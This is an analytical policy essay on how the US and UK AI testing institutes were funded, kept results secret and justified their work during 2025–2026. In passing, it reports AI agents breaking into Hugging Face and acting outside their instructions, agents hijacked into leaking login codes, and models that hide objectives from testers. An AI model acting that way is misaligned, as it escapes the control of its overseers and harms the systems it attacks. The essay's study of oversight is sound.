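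The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund's managers began to favour full repayment in May 2025, though they may accept less for urgent cybersecurity work. If CAISI has to repay the whole loan, its debt will equal its annual funding from Congress.

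### Staff

The American institute also risked losing staff. In February 2025, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 recently hired employees, including some at US AISI. The Trump administration later asked Congress for deep cuts at the Commerce Department and several science agencies in fiscal 2026. Congress mostly refused and kept funding close to earlier levels, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Scientific American reported that Democrats were still pressing Kratsios about cuts to science agencies at the January 2026 hearing.

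Even with secure funding, CAISI struggles to recruit. Kratsios told the House committee in July 2026 that the experts who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to join the government for "tours of duty". Fist said in 2025 that the people who build and test the most capable models are often in their twenties and nearly all work outside government. He thought NIST could attract some of them because it has flexible hiring rules and fairly high pay.

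Short stays in government can also create conflicts of interest. The administration's separate U.S. Tech Force programme borrows employees from companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir and guarantees that they can return to their old jobs, according to Government Executive (2026). If CAISI did the same, its staff might have to assess models built by companies they were about to rejoin.

### What American legislators asked

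Obernolte wanted to put CAISI into law so that it would outlast any one president. He told the January hearing that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". He also said CAISI's evaluations gave other regulators tools for their own industries. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* traced the idea to a bipartisan task force that in December 2024, before the institute changed its name, recommended strengthening the science of AI evaluation.

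Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the full committee, relied on the security and competitiveness arguments. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*, he warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and Chinese spying on research, and connected CAISI with protecting critical infrastructure. Another member spoke of NIST's value to manufacturing in Michigan, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Each of these reasons could win votes for CAISI, but they would call for different evidence, that tests stop hackers in one case and that standards help factories in the other.

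The same committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as a measure to authorise funding for CAISI and put the centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the existing level, but a separate spending bill would still have to provide the money. Obernolte's bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more powers.

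Obernolte thought CAISI needed about $100 million a year. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that sum, then withdrew it because he could not yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer gave a different reason, that House rules stopped members from authorising more than the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Both may be true, and in both accounts the legislators were discussing the cost of the work and the limits on spending. Neither outlet reported a demand for proof that CAISI's tests had reduced any harm.

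At the July hearing, Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had attributed to its own agents the day before. He called it a "loss of control," though it was not one in the experts' stricter sense, and said it showed how urgent CAISI's work was. A Republican legislator was using loss of control, the central fear of the safety argument, to ask for more money for CAISI, even though its mandate no longer mentioned it.

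Outside Congress, some people asked for more accountability. The National Taxpayers Union's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* warned that the government's capacity to evaluate AI was growing faster than the rules for governing it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed that companies pay fees to fund independent auditors, and that a federal clearinghouse assign an auditor to each company. They compared AI testing with crash tests for cars and trials of new drugs. The comparison supports outside testing, but crash tests are easier to evaluate because accident records can show whether cars that did well in the tests protect people better.

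### Fist's doubt about testing

Fist came closer than the legislators to asking whether testing works. He testified at a hearing about DeepSeek on 8 April 2025, two months before Howard Lutnick announced CAISI. He wanted the government to create an expert team, perhaps within US AISI, to predict what unreleased foreign models could do and judge the risks to national security. DeepSeek had surprised Washington, he said, and officials at first had only the company's own account of its abilities. CAISI's evaluation in September 2025 gave them an independent account.

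But Fist doubted that testing models before release would stop dangerous abilities from spreading. He called it "likely insufficient" because developers around the world quickly publish models with new abilities. If an American institute found that a model could help hackers and the company held it back, an open-weight model from elsewhere could soon help them too. His objection is to the last part of a full justification for an institute, the claim that its tests reduce the danger.

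Fist proposed what he called pre-deployment hardening. Before releasing a model with new hacking abilities, a company would warn the government and the operators of critical infrastructure, and use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Testers would then be giving defenders time to prepare instead of trying to keep a capability from becoming available. As evidence of urgency, Fist said that models' success rate on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 5% in 2023 to over 30% in 2024. Those figures measure capability, and he had no trial showing that hardening would work. Still, officials could count the weaknesses that defenders repaired before attackers used them.

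The best public sign that testing leads to useful work comes from the companies' documents. Transformer reported in July 2026 that documents published by OpenAI and Anthropic alongside their newest models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's larger budget and staff may explain part of the difference, although CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies didn't mention. Fixing a weakness removes one way of misusing the model, but nobody can tell from a list of weaknesses how many attackers would have used them.

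### What the British Treasury asked

HM Treasury described its *Spending Review 2025* (2025) as the first zero-based review in nearly 18 years. In such a review, officials have to justify a programme's whole budget, not just any increase. UK AISI may therefore have had to make a detailed case to the Treasury, but the government has not published one. The review's stated test was whether money went to the national priorities of security, health and the economy. An institute that promised both security and growth could meet that test without measuring its effect on either.

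DSIT reserved the right to withdraw money from research that was "not delivering the outcomes expected", but did not say in its October 2025 plan what outcomes it expected from UK AISI. In a reply to a committee, published by UK Parliament, the government explained how it would measure AI investment and sorted its research spending by purpose, including long-term growth and attracting private money. Those measures suit a growth programme, but MPs could not use them to judge whether testing had made a cyberattack less likely.

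MPs also had little chance to vote on the institute separately, because Parliament approves DSIT's spending in large blocks. DSIT's resource budget alone was £1,177.5 million in 2025–26, according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament, and UK AISI's £66 million was small enough to attract little attention.

The British government asked for similarly little when the institute still had "safety" in its name. In March 2024, the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* reported the institute's progress towards its goal of testing the most advanced AI systems, but not whether the tests had reduced harm.

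### The new money of October 2026

In October 2026, the government finally announced a large increase in UK AISI's funding, an additional £120 million, but did not say how many years the money would cover. If it spreads the sum over the three financial years from April 2027, UK AISI will have about £100 million a year instead of £60 million.

The Treasury justified the increase with the same argument about security, adoption and growth, but much had happened since 2025. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, connects the new spending with growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing. It also mentions that governments and companies had shut down websites on 22 October while they repaired serious flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a programming language many websites use. The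 shutdowns came only two days before the announcement, so they probably didn't cause the increase.

The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security. In these incidents, AI agents act outside their instructions. Kyle's 2025 press release had left out this concern, but the government was now funding a team to address it as a security matter.

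The Treasury put more new money into defences than into testing models. It allocated £165 million to biosecurity, £60 million to AI tools for cyber defence and £70 million to a centre that will search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These total £295 million, about two and a half times the increase for UK AISI. American legislators were moving in a similar direction. In September, Representative Josh Gottheimer proposed a $100 million trial that would give operators of critical infrastructure free access to frontier models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). The proposed sum is ten times what Congress gave CAISI in fiscal 2026.

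Defences are easier to justify than tests because they can be useful even if a particular AI threat never appears. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. A vaccine works against a natural outbreak as well as a deliberate attack, so the government did not need to prove that AI helps novices make weapons before paying for the lab.

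OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million between them, twice the government's contribution, mostly in credits for using their models. These credits may cost the companies less than their stated value and could introduce scientists to products they later pay for. The credits also give the government another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models UK AISI tests.

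The Bloomberg report *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) suggests that Britain's new institutions are also part of an effort to stay relevant as an "honest broker" while the country lags behind the United States and China in building frontier models. That would be a reason to fund UK AISI even if its tests did little for domestic growth, but Britain would gain influence abroad only if other countries trusted the results.

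### How far budgets reveal a standard of proof

The US government came closest to asking for proof in 2024, when President Biden required a yearly report on fixes. Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI included no such report. Biden's requirement was in a national security memorandum, so its absence from Lutnick's list does not necessarily mean that the security argument was held to a lower standard.

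Congress can require agencies to report on their AI work. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) says that in the fiscal 2026 spending package for several departments, Congress told the Treasury Department to report on its use of AI against money laundering, and the Pentagon to send regular updates on joint work with Australia and Britain that includes AI. Most of these requests cover agencies' activities rather than their results. A similar requirement for CAISI could cover how many weaknesses it found and how many of them companies fixed.

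The amounts are weak evidence of how persuasive officials found either argument. Congress kept many agencies' funding close to its earlier level in 2026, so the unchanged $10 million may reflect a general compromise rather than a judgement on CAISI. British budgets also depend on tax revenue and other departments' needs. Politics can also matter more than results. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI four days after he started. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher.

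## Test results kept secret

Ministers and legislators can ask an institute for its results before they fund it, but everyone else can judge only what it publishes. During 2026 the American institute, CAISI, published less. President Trump ordered secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop releasing its reviews of models.

Test results stay private for different reasons. Officials can classify them, which legally restricts access to people with security clearance. A company may lend an institute an unreleased model on the understanding that the findings stay confidential. Officials may also choose not to publish results they could legally release.

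### Forty evaluations

Howard Lutnick's 2025 instructions put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. Other agencies ran the classified ones, as they had since October 2024, when President Biden assigned classified cyber tests to the National Security Agency (NSA). Unclassified results were not always published either. In May 2026, Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reported that CAISI had completed 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not yet released. It had published only a few, and the best known covered Chinese models that anybody could download.

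The developer of an unreleased model has little reason to cooperate with CAISI if an embarrassing result might become public before the developer has fixed the fault.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to let CAISI test their models. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements cover evaluations before and after release, and related research. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said the new agreements would help it expand its work "in the public interest".

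### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, summarised its main provisions in a letter to two White House officials. Trump directed the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. Their agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

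Companies can choose whether to take part. Under the order, they may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no release date from which to count the 30 days.

Secret tests may give the few people who see the results better evidence than public tests would. The NSA knows how skilled attackers work and can build tasks around undisclosed software flaws, while UK AISI's public results come from simulated networks that nobody defends. But a developer could learn that the government considers its model dangerous without learning which ability caused the concern, unless the NSA director chose to explain.

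The order also changed who controls the information. Biden had required agencies to send their test results to the institute, but the three officials Budd listed do not include the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI. The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said some officials thought the order duplicated CAISI's work.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was reportedly among those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results within government. The Journal did not name its sources, and Gizmodo, which relayed the report, got no comment from the White House or CAISI.

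The Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern may have motivated the pause, but the administration gave no public reason for it. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Budd objected on 26 June, writing to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported a role for the NSA and accepted that foreign states might steal or sabotage American models. But he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He too appealed to security and competition, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe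 Chinese models.

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, twelve days after Budd's letter. This seems inconsistent with a complete ban. The administration may have exempted Chinese models, approved this one assessment, or limited the pause to models that American companies had supplied in confidence. The timing is consistent with Budd having persuaded someone, but nobody has confirmed that he did.

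The simplest explanation is that Chinese models were exempt, although this does not fit perfectly. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment also included hacking scores for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the kind of American models that had worried officials. But CAISI published those scores as a comparison, and it did not publish a full review of either model.

The institute also continued to publish work on methods. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift, which appeared on 24 November, explains how to run a study and does not assess any company's model. Public reviews of how particular models performed had largely disappeared, but the Associated Press was too broad when it wrote earlier that month that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

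### The new name and the White House

CAISI had become CAISSI by 12 October 2026. The new name follows President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". He also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November. The article relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

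Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The Associated Press gave no example of a changed finding, so the arrangement shows a risk to the centre's independence but not actual interference. However, the centre was poorly placed to resist pressure because Fall had resigned after a few months and the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director.

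HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a longer version of the same article, quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Toh saw the appointments of Clayton and a senior Pentagon official to the force as a sign that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for "executive discretion and secrecy". He thought this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Lutnick had already left civil rights and privacy out of CAISI's tasks in 2025.

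### What secrecy protects

The argument for keeping test results secret is that they can help attackers, and how much they help depends on the detail. A criminal could use scores to choose a model, and a description of a jailbreak to get past its safeguards. A full record of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack. In biology, a novice could use an account of which laboratory steps a model explains correctly to judge when to trust it.

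Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data, where they would inflate later scores. And it reassures companies that testers will not leak their trade secrets.

These are good reasons to withhold tasks, transcripts and weaknesses that a company has not yet fixed, but weaker reasons to withhold overall scores, especially once someone else has published similar ones. UK AISI had already reported in April that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, and Anthropic had publicised the model's ability to find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. American silence about Mythos in June could therefore hide little from attackers who followed public reports.

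The GLM-5.2 assessment shows how poorly the pause matched the danger. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, was good at hacking and would help build attacks if the user did not state a malicious purpose. This information is more useful to a criminal than the score of an American model they cannot get. Publishing it was still defensible, because an attacker could discover the same thing in an afternoon and businesses needed the warning.

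### What outsiders cannot check

When test results are secret, people outside government can't check what officials say about them. Lutnick said in September 2025 that DeepSeek trailed "far behind" American AI. Because CAISI published its scores, readers could see that he was right about the hacking tests but not about every comparison.

Selective publication can mislead people even when every published result is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, and an institute runs it on 40 harmless models. It will raise two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If officials announce only the alarms, the public will hear about the supposedly dangerous models but not about the 38 or so that passed. This problem can arise with any imperfect test. An administration that wanted to reassure people could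 instead announce only the passes.

Secrecy also makes a lack of public evidence hard to interpret. The most alarming results are the most likely to be classified, so published results may understate the danger. Ministers who cited no evidence in 2025 may have had some that they could not disclose, or they may have had none. The public could not have told which from a press release.

Even published scores leave a lot unchecked. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who looks only at the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so Kapoor wants testers to examine every step. In hacking tests, however, the full record of those steps is what would help an attacker most, so the most informative evidence is seldom safe to share with outsiders.

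### Publishing methods and summaries

Institutes can publish part of what they know. The table sets out the main choices, from the least open to the most.

| What an institute publishes | What outsiders can check | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| An official's verdict | Almost nothing | Which models officials fear |
| Trends, without naming models | Whether the claims agree with other tests | The general direction of progress |
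| Scores for named models | Whether the official's verdict fits the scores | Which model to choose |
| Methods and testing software | Whether the tests are sound, by running them on open-weight models | How testers work |
| Tasks and full records | Nearly everything | Attacks and advice that work |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* condensed two years of tests into charts and averages, and compared the safeguards of two systems by their release dates. In June 2026, nine days after the report of the American pause, UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which makes parts of the software behind its evaluations public. It had already released a testing toolkit called Inspect.

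Other researchers can use such software to repeat a test on an open-weight model and check the result. They can't do this with an unreleased model, so they still have to trust the institute's account of how it performed. An airline choosing an AI agent also needs to know which model is easy to hijack, and UK AISI's summary charts show only the trend.

A government could also publish how many models it tested, how many exceeded its threshold, how many weaknesses it reported and how many the companies fixed, without giving attackers anything useful. These figures would not let anyone check individual results, but they would expose selective publication and give legislators a basis for questions. Members of Congress with access to classified material could examine the results behind the figures.

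### Britain's access to American models

British testers depend on decisions by US companies and sometimes the US government. Shortly before Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI", who urged their governments to act.

In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI worked closely with Anthropic, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. LBC quotes neither Burnham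 nor the Cabinet Office denying the report, and the test of OpenAI's model does not show that Anthropic had shared its own.

MPs also had trouble reaching the institute, and they can't question secret evidence without meeting the people who hold it. On 7 September the Commons Business and Trade Committee wrote to Henry de Zoete, a director of UK AISI, to ask for an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July, but its request "went unconfirmed until this week", according to the letter published by UK Parliament.

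The institute then asked developers for more openness. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 12 October, it proposed working with companies on shared practices for developing and overseeing the most capable systems. It noted that risks were now appearing earlier, during development, when government testers may not yet have seen the model. The institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements. It named CAISSI as a partner, so the two institutes were still cooperating while the American one published less.

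### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham asked for it to be published, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and it appeared the next day. He read its main conclusion to a committee of MPs. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

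The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the reasons. The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months". UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, drawing on Politico, adds a warning that signs of recursive self-improvement may become available only after it has begun.

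The directors had to rely heavily on the companies for their evidence. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported these figures in its summary:

- In August 2026 Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- Each OpenAI researcher directed, on an average day, AI work equal to nearly six eight-hour days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

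OpenAI's figure rose about twelvefold, but it measures how much work the agents did, not how much of it was useful. According to Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledged that much of their data came from the developers' own assessments. They also said that shortages of computing power and training data, among other things, could slow progress.

UK AISI was thus in much the same position with the companies as the public is with a secretive institute. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, Inc. Russia reported, and outsiders often can't verify whether developers keep to their own risk limits. Its *Technical primer*, published with the letter, set out what evidence would help governments and the public track AI's role in building AI.

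At the same committee meeting, Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced some services offline the week before. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Downing Street was more cautious about the attack on the department, saying that its "speed and nature" suggested the use of AI tools and that investigations were continuing. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that the authorities had not yet determined who was responsible.

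A published letter accompanied the warning about losing control and explained the directors' reasoning and doubts. Burnham gave MPs no figures for the count of attacks and did not explain how investigators decide that an attack was "AI-assisted". He may have been right, and the officials who gave him the comparison may have had sound reasons to protect their sources. But a rise could also reflect investigators looking harder for signs of AI after a series of incidents, and MPs had no way to tell whether it did.

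## Whether a security argument needs less proof

When Burnham told MPs that AI-assisted attacks had multiplied, he was asking them to take his word for it. Ministers ask for that kind of trust more often on security than on transport or schools. Whether they should get it depends on the standard of proof, meaning how much evidence, and of what kind, a claim needs before a government acts on it or pays for it. Three views of how security affects that standard each fit some of what happened after 2025:

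- Security lowers the standard, because people ask fewer questions once a minister says the nation is under threat.
- Security raises the standard, because a word like "demonstrable" shuts out any danger that nobody can measure yet.
- Security changes the question, from how likely a harm is to who could cause it and with what.

### Threats and ordinary politics

The view that security lowers the standard of proof draws on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's introduction to the theory, *Key Concept* (2025), describes a process in which somebody with authority, such as a minister, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state, the economy or a way of life. An audience, such as the public or a parliament, must accept this claim before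 the minister can take emergency measures that the normal rules would not allow. Until then, the minister has made only what the theorists call a "securitizing move".

The theorists study what happens when people come to see an issue as a matter of survival, however large the danger actually is. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have suspended civil rights and gone to war over terrorism. Some critics reply that it can be right to move an issue out of normal politics, and that governments should do so for climate change. People who fear losing control of AI could make the same case for AI.

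It is hard to tell when an audience has accepted a threat. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of research on the theory, the 1998 book is vague on this point. Later scholars have proposed treating a policy change as evidence of acceptance, or looking separately for public support and a formal mandate. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support the invasion of Iraq but won the vote in Parliament.

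By these tests, Kyle made a securitizing move in February 2025, but it had little effect. He spoke of protecting the country's "way of life", but the government took no emergency powers, companies could still decline to have their models tested, and, as in the United States, the institute's new name did not at first bring a bigger budget. The theory better fits events in 2026, when President Trump ordered classified tests and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. These steps kept evidence from public view, although Trump used an ordinary executive order and companies could still refuse to take part.

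The theory also applies to the safety argument. The researchers and executives who called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority warned of a literal threat to survival, whereas Lutnick named cyber, biological and chemical risks without claiming that they threatened the nation's existence. If talk of survival were enough to lower the standard of proof, loss of control should have stayed in the mandates more easily than hacking did.

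Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, applied the theory to official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, published from 2023 to 2025. They linked terms that tended to occur within 15 words of each other. In the American texts, the best-connected term was "risk", linked to about 39% of the others, and "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability". Guo and Zhang concluded that American officials treat threats as risks to measure and reduce, which is far from emergency politics. But their American texts include Biden's 2023 executive order, so the results can't show what changed in 2025. The central term in the Chinese texts was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so the distinction Kyle drew by changing one word would be hard to draw in Chinese.

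According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, people accept abstract threats more easily because they have no direct experience to contradict them, and security agencies can add to this effect by classifying information. A minister would then need less evidence to warn voters about a hidden backdoor than about online fraud, which many of them have experienced.

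### Arms races and missing thresholds

Two critiques of American AI policy also hold that talk of security weakens scrutiny, though neither relies on securitization theory by name. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that officials who equate leadership in AI with national security turn policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of survival. He calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that rules could remove. It depends on three premises:

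1. A country that gets ahead by dropping its rules will stay ahead.
2. Rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Getting there first brings more security than a hasty release costs.

Companies have used this reasoning too. In its submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security.

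Abiri disputes the first premise with figures from Stanford. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These votes may understate the American lead, since CAISI later found DeepSeek almost level with American models on general knowledge but far behind them in hacking. Still, the eight-month lead that CAISI estimates is also short.

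If Abiri is right, the lower standard of proof mainly helps opponents of regulation. Officials who demand evidence of danger before they regulate may ask for none when told that regulation endangers the country. But Abiri also goes beyond his evidence when he writes that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands" and "guarantees" the release of systems that people cannot control. The trial with 153 novices found nothing close to the first claim, and Bengio's experts disagreed about whether loss of control was even plausible. People who want more regulation can also use security arguments to make weak evidence sound stronger.

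In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) examine risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more than about 100 deaths a year per million. Engineers set similar limits for equipment. The strictest grade on one common scale allows a protective system to fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. Starr thought technical experts should calculate a risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept.

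Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups now use a supposed arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify military systems that would fail the older standards. Starr developed his methods while the United States was competing with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, so a hostile rival doesn't force a government to give up numerical standards.

The ministers' 2025 statements contain no such threshold. When CAISI reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey an attacker, officials had not agreed on a rate at which a model becomes unfit for government work. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a score without a threshold leaves the decision to whoever interprets it.

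Their remedy is harder to apply to the dangers the institutes study. Reactor valves and pumps fail often enough for engineers to estimate how often a reactor will fail, but nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics. Khlaaf and Myers West also want evaluators to test a system for a particular use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. And they wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which made worries about autonomous AI harder to dismiss as speculation.

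### What "demonstrable" lets in

In speaking of "demonstrable risks," Lutnick seems to promise the discipline that Khlaaf and Myers West want. A tester can show that a model solves a hacking challenge or answers a question about viruses, but nobody can show in the same way that a future model will escape control. On this view, the security argument won in 2025 because it met a stricter standard of proof.

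But the risks an institute can demonstrate depend on which tests somebody has paid for. Self-replication skills became measurable because the British institute built RepliBench, and the American institute commissioned DualChem because it had no public test of its own for the kind of chemistry DualChem covers. An institute that looked only at risks it could already demonstrate would never build the first test for a new one. Since the institutes write many of the tests, the government can keep a danger off the list of demonstrated risks by not asking them to study it.

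The phrase also favours dangers that are easy to see. Seth and Sankarapu, who doubt that behavioural tests can rule out a hidden objective, call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if that type of evidence could not support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but a standard that admits only what testers can observe will give most weight to what a model does when asked and least to what it does only when nobody is testing it.

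Hidden behaviour can sometimes be demonstrated, though. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internal workings did much better than a team without access to the data. CAISI is well placed to run such searches on Chinese open-weight models, but for most leading American models it would need deeper access than developers usually give.

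In any case, Lutnick did not hold his own three examples to this standard.

### Who could do it, and with what

Security agencies rarely wait for a threat to be demonstrated. In a threat assessment, analysts judge an actor's intentions and abilities together, and often its opportunities too. Britain's nuclear weapons could destroy American cities, but American planners don't treat Britain as a threat, since it has no wish to attack. A hostile group with no weapons and no way to get them is not much of a threat either.

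Engineers can also treat many accidents as chance events with a steady average rate, but an attacker looks for a weak point and tries again. In CAISI's tests, agents on American models tried to send out login codes in 4% of attempted hijackings. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. A bank might accept a 4% rate for harmless mistakes but could not accept it for hijackings. In this respect, a model has to meet a higher standard under the security argument than under the safety argument.

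To complete a threat assessment, a government needs to know who has tried to make a weapon, how skilled they are, and what money and materials they can get. Testing institutes measure only what a model would add, so intelligence agencies and police have to supply this information. That is a good reason for UK AISI to work with GCHQ, and for CAISI to chair a taskforce that includes the National Security Agency. The public statements of 2025 were incomplete as threat assessments. Kyle named criminals without describing how they used AI, and Lutnick did not say who would use the biological or chemical weapons.

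It is easier to assert an enemy's intentions than its abilities. *'Securitization' revisited* opens with George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Saddam's hostility was obvious, but inspectors found no such stockpiles after the invasion. Thin evidence of a capability can look convincing when it concerns a known enemy. Analysts also reasonably expect an enemy to hide things, so a search that finds nothing may do little to change their minds.

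Intelligence about intentions usually stays secret as well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses AI oversight by criteria from political theory, including that a government should give the people bound by its decisions reasons they could reasonably accept. Secret evidence makes that difficult. This objection is weaker against voluntary tests, which bind nobody, than it would be against a ban on a foreign company's models.

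### Acting early or waiting

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio's experts described applies to all these dangers. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits, it may be too late to prepare.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence is enough. Suppose a harm would cost *L* and has a probability *p* of happening this year. A measure costs *C* and would prevent a share *e* of the harm. The measure is worth its cost if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the government should act once *p* exceeds *C* / (*e* × *L*). For a harm of £10 billion and a measure that halves it:

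- a testing programme that costs £60 million a year, about what Britain plans to spend on UK AISI, is worthwhile if the harm is more than 1.2% likely;
- a set of restrictions that costs the economy £2 billion a year is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 40% likely.

The amount of proof a government needs depends on the cost of acting and the size of the harm, not on whether a minister calls the harm a safety risk or a security threat. Tests are cheap, so weak evidence can justify them, but bans and licences need stronger evidence.

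The calculation has two weaknesses. If *L* is large enough, almost any probability of harm justifies testing, as in Sunak's case for preparing against loss of control. And nobody knows *e*, the share of the harm that testing prevents. If that share is 5% instead of half, the probability of harm must be 12% to justify the programme. If it is zero, no evidence of danger can justify the cost.

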